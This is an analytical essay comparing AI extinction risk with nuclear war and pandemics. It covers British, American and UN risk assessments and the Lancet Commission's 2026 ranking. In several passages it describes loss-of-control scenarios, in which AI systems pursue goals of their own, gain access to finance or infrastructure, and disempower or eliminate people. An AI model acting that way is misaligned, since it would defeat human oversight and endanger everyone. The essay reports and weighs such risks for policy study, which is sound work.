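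Two nuclear bombs killed well over 100,000 people in 1945, and pandemics have killed many millions. AI has caused no disaster on either scale. This difference matters less when comparing risks of human extinction, which no war or disease has caused either. Forecasts of a nuclear winter that would kill almost everyone also rely on models and judgement.

A country can't build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can look for both. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. Krueger pointed out that very few companies make them, and argued that governments could stop the development of superintelligence by getting rid of the chips and the factories. But counting chips would not reveal what a system could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes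 or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Training AI resembles a nuclear programme because it needs scarce equipment, but a finished model is easy to copy, so once someone has stolen or published one, controlling it is more like containing a pathogen.

Private companies build the most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons and still own all nuclear weapons. In his October speech, Sunak objected that only the developers were testing their models and said they should not mark their own homework. This difference between AI and nuclear weapons could shrink. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a government programme to build artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb.

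AI has large benefits, whereas nobody wants a pandemic and the main benefit claimed for nuclear weapons is that they deter attacks. AI can help doctors diagnose disease and scientists develop drugs, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could even help countries monitor arms-control agreements. Governments therefore have good reasons to reject a general ban on AI. Aguirre proposes to keep most of the benefits by allowing AI tools built for particular purposes and prohibiting superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe, but this would work only if officials could tell such tools from superintelligence.

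A nuclear war starts when someone orders a launch, even if a false alarm led to the order. A natural pandemic needs no such decision, and AI could cause harm with or without one. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race between states to build superintelligence: falling behind a rival, starting a war and losing control of the AI. They regard the third as new because the winner of a past arms race did not have to worry that its missiles would pursue goals of their own. Fear of retaliation may stop a leader from launching a nuclear weapon, but it would not prevent an accident the leader never intended, which makes loss of control more like a laboratory leak than a nuclear attack.

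These differences weaken the case for copying nuclear policy, as Altman and two colleagues had done a week before the statement when they proposed an agency modelled on nuclear inspections. They don't show that AI is a smaller danger. AI could be harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies can copy it, governments want to use it, and it might cause a disaster without anyone ordering an attack.

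### Critics and replies

LeCun responded to the statement on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not yet exist. The signatories had not said where AI ranked among those risks, but his objection also applies to making it a priority, since governments have limited time for dangers that may never arrive. Hendrycks replied that governments should prepare before a catastrophe, not after it. He gave the example of COVID-19, saying that few members of the public had thought about pandemics before it.

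The argument that AI was too immature to worry about has weakened since 2023. Aguirre told the Canadian committee that AI could already prove new theorems and write complex code, which had seemed decades or more away when he helped found his institute. Those abilities make very capable systems more plausible, but they don't show whether people could control such systems.

Two sceptics put their case to the US Senate's 2023 forums on AI. Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, traced most doomsday scenarios to the idea of a "God-like" AI and called it misleading to claim that developers were playing God. She worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank. Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, complained that the media amplified sensational claims about hypothetical harms and neglected balanced accounts of actual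 risks. He wanted stricter rules for AI applications with many users, whatever technology they relied on.

Ng also made the most direct accusation of self-interest. He told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Altman had supported requiring the makers of the most advanced models to get government licences, a rule that could burden small competitors more than OpenAI.

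Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which did not fit Ng's theory. A commercial motive also does not explain why Kane, Parthemore or the many academics signed. Hendrycks told Roose that company leaders had been expressing these fears in private for some time. If that is true, they are less likely to have invented the fears to influence regulation.

The accusation is stronger against the companies than against the statement. Executives who say their product could contribute to human extinction, yet continue to develop it as fast as they can, invite doubts about their sincerity. But companies that oppose regulation also have money at stake, and Meta, whose leaders did not sign, was giving away its models at the time. The motives of either side are poor evidence about the size of the risk.

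Other critics worried that talk of extinction would distract from harms AI was already causing, a claim researchers have since tested in experiments. Hendrycks answered that regulators could address "urgent, ongoing harms" such as disinformation at the same time as the more extreme risks.

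## Government and United Nations risk assessments

Some governments publish lists of dangers to guide emergency planning. Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008, and recent editions score pandemics and nuclear conflict abroad for likelihood and impact but do not score AI on either. In the United States, Congress put AI on the same list as nuclear war and pandemics in 2022, the year before the Center for AI Safety's statement. A United Nations survey published in 2025 ranked AI 17th.

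### How the British register works

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of the secret National Security Risk Assessment. For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely ones. They then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in a fixed period. The 2025 register uses five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that malicious threats get a shorter period because they can change much more quickly.

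For accidents and natural hazards, government departments base the odds on data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh what the attackers want and can do against how vulnerable the targets are. They also score seven kinds of harm from 0 to 5, including harm to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and combine these into one impact score. These are the bands for likelihood and for two of the impact measures:

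| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The two scores give each danger a place on a grid of 25 squares. Experts from industry, charities and universities review the scores.

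The 2025 pandemic scenario has the top impact score. Officials imagined a respiratory disease that spreads without any successful attempt to slow it. Half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, which comes to as many as 840,000 deaths, or 1.25% of the population. That is an eighth of the 10% death rate that defines a global catastrophe in the forecasting studies. On deaths alone, any disaster that killed more than 1,000 people would get the same score, even if it killed everybody in Britain, because the scale has no higher band.

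The scores also mainly measure harm to Britain, even when the disaster happens abroad. A nuclear war in Asia that killed millions could therefore get a lower impact score than a national power cut.

### Pandemics and war on the grid

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the newest edition. These are the positions of some of its entries, with AI added for comparison:

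| Danger | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 (catastrophic) | 5–25% |
| Terrorist attacks in public places | 4 (significant) | Above 25% |
| Deliberate disruption of space systems | 4 (significant) | 5–25% |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving Britain or its allies | 4 (significant) | 1–5% |
| Cyberattacks on infrastructure | 3 (moderate) | 5–25% |
| Conventional attack on Britain | Secret | Secret |
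| Nuclear attack on Britain | Secret | Secret |
| AI | No score | No score |

"Nuclear miscalculation" means that one state misreads another's intentions and launches a nuclear strike. The scenario is a limited nuclear conflict between two countries other than Britain. Officials expect that it would affect Britain through economic disruption, refugees, and British citizens in the region needing help. This entry was in the 5–25% band in the 2023 and 2025 editions and moved down to 1–5% in 2026, while the deliberate disruption of space systems moved up from 1–5% to 5–25%. Because the bands are wide, a move between them could reflect either a large or a very small change in the estimate.

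The 110 nuclear specialists surveyed in 2024 gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill ten million people before 2045. The British estimate of 1–5% covers five years at most, but its scenario doesn't require nearly as many deaths. Both estimates could be right if most limited nuclear conflicts killed far fewer than ten million people.

The public grid leaves out the nuclear danger that would matter most to Britain, a nuclear attack on the British mainland or British interests overseas. A footnote in the register mentions a separate scenario for such an attack, but the details are secret. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* describes an attack with missiles and cyber operations, but that scenario's position on the grid is secret too. Readers therefore can't tell from the register whether officials consider a nuclear attack on Britain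 more or less likely than a pandemic.

### AI as a chronic risk

Officials classify AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, national security or people's way of life. The grid covers only "acute" risks, separate events that call for an emergency response. The 2020 register included chronic risks, but the UK government left them out of the main entries in its *National Risk Register* (2023) and promised a new way of assessing them. The 2023 register's short passage on AI mentioned "a range of potential risks" and uncertainty about how far AI would transform society. It also announced the summit held at Bletchley later that year.

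The 2025 edition listed AI as one of 26 chronic risks and grouped it with end-to-end encryption and the dominance of large technology companies. Its examples of harm from AI were false information and, if Britain handled the technology badly, a less competitive economy. The UK government kept the full analysis secret until that July, when it published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It doesn't rank the 26 risks or estimate their probabilities. Officials collected evidence from published research, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped which risks were likely to affect one another.

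The 2026 edition added seven entries: a cyberattack on the water system, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a wider digital failure, interference in democracy, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. Defence Online (2026) linked the additions partly to AI's role in speeding up cyberattacks. AI could contribute to several of these events, but none of the entries involves people losing control of an AI system.

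The grid doesn't rank AI because the government classifies it as a chronic risk, so AI's absence doesn't show that the government considers it less serious than the risks listed. The grid does include African horse sickness, a disease that has never reached Britain and doesn't infect people, because officials could describe an outbreak and estimate its likelihood.

The government counts some of AI's danger under other headings. Whenever officials update the register, departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, could make emergencies more likely or more severe. If AI makes cyberattacks easier, cyberattack entries should get higher scores. The government therefore treats AI as an amplifier of other risks, much as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has done.

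This approach works well for climate change, which is also a chronic risk. Climate change causes much of its harm through floods, droughts and heatwaves, which all have their own entries. Loss of control of an advanced AI system has no such entry. If it led to a power cut, the entry for power cuts would cover some of the damage, but no entry would cover AI systems that stayed in control permanently.

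A member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not reply directly, but said that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which does include them. So at least one part of the government has considered loss of control, but separately from the grid on which a pandemic has a public score.

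### Could AI have a place on the grid?

The largest obstacle is choosing a scenario. To write a reasonable worst case, officials must decide which versions of a disaster are too unlikely to plan for. Past pandemics help them judge how fast a new disease might spread and how many people it might kill. For AI, one expert might consider a hospital system that fails for a week the worst plausible case, while another might choose human extinction. These scenarios would belong in very different squares, and no past disaster can show which expert is right.

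A poorly chosen scenario can matter even for a familiar danger such as a pandemic. Before 2023, officials based the pandemic entry on an illness like influenza, partly because they expected a plan for influenza to work for other diseases that spread through the air. But a coronavirus caused the pandemic of 2020. The entry now has variants for several kinds of virus and routes of infection, and AI would probably need several scenarios too.

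AI is also hard to assess with either of the two methods for estimating likelihood. The method for attacks depends on what a human enemy wants and can do, and the method for accidents works best with a record of past failures. A system that pursued its own goals would behave like an attacker, but its makers might have given it those goals by accident. Officials would first have to choose whether to assess the risk over two years or five.

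The short periods would lower AI's score even if officials solved these problems. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists judged nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but AI more likely to cause one by 2050. In another written answer, *Climate Change*, Jarvis (2025) says the register covers events likely to occur within two to five years. A danger that may grow quickly after 2031 would look small in a register published in 2026, although preparing for it might take much longer than five years.

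Still, the British grid has squares for very unlikely disasters. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2030, a period of about four and a half years. On the grid, this would score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The panel's figure for slow AI progress, 0.08%, would lower the likelihood score to 1, and its figure for rapid progress, 1%, is on the border between 2 and 3. Officials could show that range with the lines the register already uses to represent uncertainty around each danger's position.

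Scores for well-understood dangers can also be badly wrong. In 2025, failure of the water supply had an impact score of 1, the lowest possible. Eighteen months later its score was 5, because officials had found that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. A score for AI might need similar corrections, but the government evidently publishes scores even when they may be unreliable.

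The register's purpose gives officials a better defence. They choose a representative set of disasters and prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. The main readers are people such as local emergency planners, who could do little about a superintelligence but could keep a hospital running without power. This is a good reason to leave loss of control out of a local emergency plan, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a document that the government presents as its assessment of the most serious risks to the country.

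### The American list of six hazards

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the worst dangers over the next 30 years. Congress named six, listed alphabetically rather than by severity: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes.

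The Act, as quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, defines an "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is narrower than Ord's definition, which also covers permanent disempowerment. The Act defines a "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Permanent disempowerment could meet this second definition, but so could many lesser disasters, because the definition sets no minimum number of deaths.

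The two agencies turned to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND (2024) published the assessment that October. The Act also called for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it, so Congress meant the assessment to inform emergency planning.

RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter introducing the report, summarizes its finding that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably increase further in the coming decade. Supervolcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts don't become more frequent from one decade to the next, so most of the increase must come from the other four dangers, which people either cause or can make worse.

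The report's chapter on AI covers nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the breakdown of economic and political systems, and "global human disempowerment". Nuclear war and pandemics also have their own chapters, so adding up the risks from the six hazards would count some disasters twice. Disempowerment is the clearest example of a danger that would be missing from the list without an entry for AI.

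The evidence for the six risks is very uneven. Geologists can date ancient eruptions and astronomers can track asteroids, so they can estimate how often such disasters happen. Nuclear war has no comparable record, but researchers know how many weapons exist and have studied past crises and false alarms. Much of the risk from AI depends on systems that nobody has built yet. Listing all six together is a reasonable guide to what deserves study, but it could suggest that scientists understand them equally well.

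The 30-year period is better suited to assessing AI than the British one because it extends past 2050, and the tournament specialists ranked AI above nuclear weapons as a risk by that date. There would have been much less reason to include AI in an assessment covering only the next five years.

### AI in American threat assessments

American intelligence agencies also report to Congress each year on threats to the United States. In the 2016 report, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, discussed AI as an emerging technology. He expected it to help foreign countries develop weapons and intelligence systems, and also mentioned accidents and unemployment.

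Ten years later, AI was far more prominent. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls it a "major subtheme" of the assessment published that March, especially in combat and economic competition. The headline's "top global threat" is a stronger claim, since it suggests that AI was ranked near the top of a list rather than discussed throughout the sections on other threats.

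Kozlowskyj (2026) writes in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* that the report treats AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power and identifies China as the most prominent competitor. On this view, falling behind in AI would endanger the United States. Two people could therefore both be right that AI threatens national security but want opposite policies. Someone worried about loss of control might want all countries to slow down, while an official worried about China might want the United States to speed up.

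Much of this emphasis comes from the agencies' job, which is to study foreign governments, terrorists and other adversaries, including what they might do with a technology. An American company that lost control of its own AI system would fit less easily into such a report. The growing attention to AI since 2016 is therefore good evidence that the agencies now consider it more important to rivalry between states, but it is little help in judging whether they have become more worried about human extinction.

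The 2026 report also left out disinformation, according to Defense One. The Bulletin's board had called false information a threat multiplier a year earlier, and the World Economic Forum's panel ranked it second among risks over a two-year horizon. There is no reason to think convincing fakes had become harder to make, so the omission probably reflects the agencies' priorities more than a fall in the danger.

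### The United Nations survey

Like the World Economic Forum, the United Nations surveyed people for its first Global Risk Report. The more than 1,100 respondents came from governments, business, civil society and universities in 136 countries. On the questionnaire (United Nations, 2024), they rated the likelihood of each risk from 1, "extremely unlikely", to 7, "extremely likely". The Independent Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities* dates the report to 3 July 2025.

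The report ranks risks by "importance", which combines likelihood with severity, as Voronoi, a data-graphics site, explains. The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* gives these scores for some of the risks:

| Risk | Rank | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to act on climate change | 1st | 37.2 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 3rd | 35.4 |
| Large-scale war | 10th | 32.6 |
| Biological risks | 11th | 32.3 |
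| New pandemic | 12th | 32.1 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16th | 31.1 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17th | 31.0 |
| Concentration of power through technology | 19th | 30.8 |

AI and weapons of mass destruction are only a tenth of a point apart, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other. War is seven places above AI but leads by only 1.6 points. Replacing a few dozen respondents might have changed the order.

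The AI item includes other new technologies, as the World Economic Forum's did before 2024. Like the Forum's list, this one splits some dangers between items. For example, a company or government that used AI to take control of a country could count under AI or under the concentration of power.

The scores appear to be the product of two ratings, severity and likelihood, each on a seven-point scale, which would make the maximum 49. If so, the method underweights disasters that are severe but unlikely. Human extinction, rated 7 for severity and 2 for likelihood, would score 14, while a moderate problem rated 4 on both would score 16. Yet the difference in severity between the two is far greater than the ratio of 7 to 4. AI's 17th place is therefore weak evidence about how respondents saw its most extreme dangers.

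The report lists AI among eleven "global vulnerabilities", along with pandemics and biological risks. Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* describes these as risks for which the world is not prepared. AI made the list despite ranking 17th in importance, while at least three of the ten most important risks did not. Respondents apparently thought that governments and international organisations had better ways to deal with some of the larger problems. Diplomats, for instance, have decades of experience with war and treaties but very little with advanced AI.

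Preparedness is a useful addition because it is closer to the question a government faces when deciding where to spend more. The superforecasters of 2022 ranked nuclear weapons as a more likely cause of catastrophe than AI but gave AI the largest share of new money. A respondent to the United Nations survey could likewise think war more important than AI and still want AI to receive more attention.

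Press coverage sometimes confused importance with preparedness. IISD's headline, *Inaugural report identifies AI, frontier tech as top risks in 2025-2031*, puts AI at the top, which fits its place among the vulnerabilities but not its rank by importance. The first of the UN secretary-general's commitments that IISD lists is on disinformation, for which he promised an immediate task team.

### Official reasons for not giving odds

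The British government has explained its caution about AI in several documents. Its chronic risk analysis argues that ordinary estimates of probability and impact work less well for dangers that last for years and affect many parts of society. An earlier assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, looked no further than 2025 and left out military risks because the technology was changing rapidly, researchers did not agree on how to measure and compare models, and the same model could do many different things.

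British officials have also used scenarios, which are descriptions of several possible futures with no estimate of how likely each one is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated a set first developed in 2023 and still called the course of AI "highly uncertain". Scenarios can help a department check whether its plans would work if something unexpected happened, but they can't give a minister the rough odds needed to divide a budget between AI safety and vaccines.

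These reasons are convincing for gradual harms. Nobody could sensibly give the probability that AI will "affect jobs" or "reduce trust", because such changes have no clear start and vary in degree. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) described AI in these terms, as a long-term challenge to the economy, jobs and social trust. The reasons are less convincing for a sudden disaster with a defined death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly asked its panels how likely such a disaster is, and they have given answers, though uncertain ones.

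Another reason for caution may be that an official figure would carry more weight than a forecaster's. A department that put the chance of losing control of AI at 1% would have to defend the number to Parliament and explain what it was doing about the risk. Survey respondents give private opinions, and nobody has to justify the average. That may be why the United Nations and the World Economic Forum can rank AI in each of their surveys, while the British government, which makes a department responsible for each risk, has not put AI on the grid.

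In April 2026, four MPs from different parties wrote to ministers asking them to give Parliament and the public the analysis behind the chronic technology risks, including AI (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The government had published its general analysis of chronic risks nine months earlier, but the science department's assessment of loss of control over AI is in a separate register. If the government published even a broad likelihood band for that risk, people could compare its view of AI with its view of pandemics for the first time.

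## The Lancet Commission's ranking of October 2026

In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health placed AI in its top class of threats, alongside nuclear war and above pandemics, conventional war and climate change. The medical journal The Lancet had announced the commission in December 2022. Its chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. They launched the report on 11 October at the World Health Summit in Berlin.

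The announcement, IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), did not mention AI. It listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass and drug-resistant infections, and allowed for others. In Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease* (2026), Murray recalls that AI was on the commissioners' list from their first discussions and that it met with "a lot of giggling". The podcast summary *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, from the American think tank CSIS, called malicious use of AI a "wildcard" when the commissioners still planned to publish at the Munich Security Conference in February.

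### Counting healthy years

The commission measures threats in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. When someone dies, researchers count the years a person of that age could still have lived, using a standard table of long life expectancies. In the table IHME used for its 2019 estimates, a death at birth counts as about 89 lost years and a death at 90 as between seven and eight. A year of illness counts as a fraction of a DALY, and the fraction is larger for more severe illnesses. For scale, Kanem said at the launch that COVID-19 had caused the loss of roughly 500 million healthy years (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*).

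Measuring harm in healthy years lost puts obesity and nuclear war on one scale. It also makes extinction a finite loss, because the count leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If extinction came when nine billion people were alive and they lost an average of 60 healthy years each, the total loss would be 540 billion years. Pamlin and Armstrong included later generations in 2015 and therefore treated extinction as infinitely bad.

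### The best and worst plausible futures

IHME's forecasts start from a reference scenario, the most likely future if recent trends continue, according to the World Health Summit's *Future Health Scenario Platform*. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the world loses 246 billion healthy years to disease and injury between 2025 and 2100 in the commission's baseline forecast.

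The commission compares threats by their "amenable" loss, the gap between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one. As Murray explained on IHME's podcast, the researchers looked at how each threat had developed in different countries over about the past 35 years, then asked what would happen if the whole world followed the best or the worst of those paths. No country has reduced obesity, for example, but it has risen only a little in some and soared in others. The researchers estimated the heart disease, cancer and diabetes that would result from each path, and the difference was 23.1 billion healthy years.

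A disease that caused the loss of 20 billion years in both futures would have an amenable loss of zero. Murray defended using a range by arguing that a forecast can change the policies it depends on, so a single prediction may make itself false or true.

The loss from low educational attainment is 16.1 billion years, more than two thirds of it in sub-Saharan Africa. Schooling improves health, but women with more schooling also tend to have fewer children, and a smaller population has less disease. Some of the loss therefore comes from illness among people who would not exist in the better future. Someone who cares only about making each life healthier might want to exclude that part.

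A major threat also had to pass a threshold of one billion healthy years lost by 2100, about the loss from two COVID-19 pandemics. At the launch, Kanem applied this threshold to the total loss in the reference scenario, whereas Dockrill applies it to the avoidable loss. A disease that took three billion healthy years whatever governments did would therefore pass the threshold in Kanem's account but not in Dockrill's.

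### Where AI comes in the order

The commission arranged the threats in a pyramid, which the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes. The top level holds threats that could cause human extinction by 2100. There are two, malicious use of AI and a nuclear conflict that leads to famine. The middle level holds 15 "major catastrophic threats":

- **Diseases and health risks:** obesity, smoking, high alcohol use, high blood pressure, poor mental health, unhealthy ageing, childhood malnutrition, antimicrobial resistance and natural pandemics.
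- **Social and political conditions:** low educational attainment, income inequality, conventional armed conflict and the collapse of international health aid.
- **Environmental dangers:** air pollution and climate change.

The bottom level covers a wider range of health problems.

Obesity has the largest avoidable loss of the 15, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality. The figures for the top two threats appear in ifeng's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news portal. They warrant some caution because the article also contains a clear error about the AI risks in the report.

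| Threat | Healthy years lost, 2025–2100 | Equivalent in COVID-19 pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | 46 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | 32 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion | 21 |
| Nuclear conflict with famine | 9.35 billion | 19 |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 4 |

The expected loss of healthy years from AI is less than half the loss from obesity. It differs from the loss from nuclear conflict by only about 11%. If the commission had ranked all 17 threats by healthy years alone, AI could have come no higher than third. The commission put AI at the top of the pyramid because it might kill everyone.

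Natural pandemics would match AI's 10.4 billion years if a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 struck about every three and a half years until 2100. The climate figure, from Cribb's *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (2026), is the difference between high and low emissions. It is low partly because, as Murray notes, the largest effects of today's emissions will come in the next century, after the forecast ends.

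Cribb reports a forecast that conventional wars will kill 81 million people by 2100, mainly in Africa, and ifeng gives 133 million deaths for nuclear conflict. The two numbers probably measure different things. Wars have killed people in every recent decade, so 81 million is a guess at what will happen. If the nuclear figure is an expected value, like the commission's figures for healthy years, it averages many futures with no nuclear war and a few with billions of deaths, so hardly anyone would expect a toll close to 133 million.

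Readers can't add the losses together, because the threats overlap. One person's heart attack could count towards obesity, smoking, high blood pressure and poor education.

### From odds to healthy years

Murray said the commission had too little data to build statistical models for the top two threats. The researchers did some modelling of nuclear conflict using near misses, and Cribb quotes their count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Otherwise they relied on the opinions of specialists, members of the public and superforecasters.

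The AI odds that Anderson quotes from the report come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. Cribb gives a collective estimate of 10%, which matches neither group's figure.

If extinction means the loss of 540 billion healthy years, as assumed above, the expected loss is 2.1 billion years using the superforecasters' odds and 16.2 billion using the specialists' odds. The first figure would put AI just above climate change, and the second would tie it with low educational attainment. The reported 10.4 billion lies between them and would correspond to a 1.9% chance of extinction if extinction were the only harm counted.

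Lesser disasters should also count, so the next table adds the tournament's odds of a global catastrophe and gives the same sums for nuclear weapons. The sums are based on the assumption that a catastrophe short of extinction kills a fifth of humanity, a loss of 108 billion healthy years. They are illustrative and not the commission's own, and rounding affects some totals.

| Whose odds | From extinction | From lesser catastrophes | Total |
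|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 3.9 billion |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.4 billion | 4.2 billion | 4.6 billion |
| AI, AI specialists | 16.2 billion | 9.7 billion | 25.9 billion |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear specialists | 3.0 billion | 8.0 billion | 11.0 billion |

The superforecasters' odds put nuclear weapons first, but the specialists' odds put AI first by a wide margin. Someone who trusted nuclear specialists about nuclear war but thought AI specialists were too pessimistic about AI would put nuclear weapons ahead by almost three to one.

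The superforecasters' ranking also depends on how deadly the lesser catastrophes are. Nuclear weapons rank first if these catastrophes kill more than about 14% of humanity on average; otherwise AI does. The average number of healthy years lost per death doesn't affect this result, as long as it is the same for both dangers. The specialists' ranking doesn't depend on what share of people the lesser catastrophes kill.

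The reported totals of 10.4 and 9.35 billion both fall between the superforecasters' and specialists' totals in the table. A mixture of the two groups' odds could explain this, but so could other assumptions. The small gap between the totals suggests that nuclear wars short of extinction add a lot to the nuclear total, because AI would be far ahead on either group's odds if only extinction counted.

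Dividing 9.35 billion healthy years lost by 133 million deaths gives about 70 years per death, roughly the loss IHME's 2019 table assigns to a death at age 19. That is high for a disaster that kills people of all ages, but famine is especially dangerous to young children, and the total should also include illness and injury among survivors. The two reported figures are therefore at least compatible.

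The "amenable" loss may also mean something different for the top two threats. No country has reduced obesity, so even the best plausible future contains a lot of it. For AI and nuclear war, the best plausible future is presumably one with no disaster. If the commission calculated the amenable loss that way, it treated the whole expected loss from AI as avoidable but only part of the loss from obesity, which would move AI up the list relative to obesity.

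### What "malicious use" covers

The commission's label for the AI threat suggests a person with bad intentions, and Murray and Kanem's most frequent example is someone using AI to design a biological weapon. Murray argues that such a weapon could be deadlier than a natural disease. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly normally stops spreading, but a terrorist would not care whether the virus survived in the long run.

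The commission included loss of control. Cribb quotes a passage that calls it "the final pathway" and describes AI systems that develop their own goals, gain access to financial networks or infrastructure, and disempower or eliminate people. Cribb also lists other routes: the collapse of government and social systems, the deliberate destruction of financial systems, and AI-generated falsehoods in medicine, politics and food supply. ifeng's article is therefore wrong to call biological weapons the only route to extinction in the report.

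The label is also narrower than the odds behind it. The tournament's question covered extinction from AI, whether or not anyone had used the AI maliciously. To get a figure for malicious use alone, the commission would have had to reduce the 0.4% and 3% by some unknown amount.

If AI systems permanently took control of the world but kept people well fed and free of disease, the loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) could be close to zero, although Ord would call the outcome an existential catastrophe.

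The pyramid has no clear place for pandemics engineered without AI, because its middle level covers natural pandemics and its top level covers pathogens designed with AI.

The commissioners excluded three other possible causes of extinction. They judged asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes too unlikely before 2100. They left out mirror life, which had worried the Bulletin's board, because nobody has made it yet and they thought it too early to estimate the harm. Murray said in the Stanford Medicine interview that an audience member at a talk there had urged him to include mirror life. An AI system capable of taking over the world does not exist yet either, so the same objection could apply to it, although forecasters had already produced odds for AI.

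### How the press reported it

bdnews24's *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) named both dangers and put nuclear conflict first. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) also named both, with AI first, and its summary noted that the likelihood of each "remains low".

Other outlets left nuclear war out of the titles they used for sharing on social media. The sharing title of Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) mentioned only AI, although the title on the article itself began with nuclear war. The sharing title of *The Lancet* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, warned that AI could destroy humanity by 2100, while the summary named AI and nuclear conflict together as the main threats. People who saw only the shared links would not have known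 that the commission had put nuclear war in the same class as AI.

The ifeng headline made the strongest claim, that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. This has some support, since both groups in the 2022 tournament gave AI higher odds of causing extinction. But the article also says AI would do far more damage than nuclear conflict, though the totals it gives are 10.4 billion years for AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. The difference is about two COVID-19 pandemics over 75 years, which is tiny compared with the disagreement about the odds.

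The Oxford survey projected the likelihood of human extinction this century in 2008, though Cribb calls the report the first international scientific study to do so. The odds the commission used for AI were four years old.

### Objections and the commissioners' answers

Kanem said at the launch that the definition of a threat was "deliberately inclusive" and covered the largest causes of future health loss that policy can change. The list therefore includes both obesity and nuclear war, and an obvious objection is that they don't belong together. On IHME's podcast, the presenter described the result as "not a policy ranking", and Murray said the main message was how many very large threats there are, not which would cause the most loss. He thinks that concentrating on one danger at a time gives governments a false sense of security.

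This answer is reasonable for the middle of the pyramid, where all the threats are harming people now or have done so before. It is less convincing for the top, because a separate class for extinction is a ranking in any ordinary sense, and the commissioners chose it knowing that AI and nuclear war would be its only members.

According to ifeng, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that figures such as 10% or 20% for an AI disaster are unscientific because they can be neither falsified nor verified. The article presents her comment as part of a debate that began before the commission's launch, but her objection applies equally to the odds of 0.4% and 3%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at zero. Even if he is right, most of the commission's 75-year period comes after 2030.

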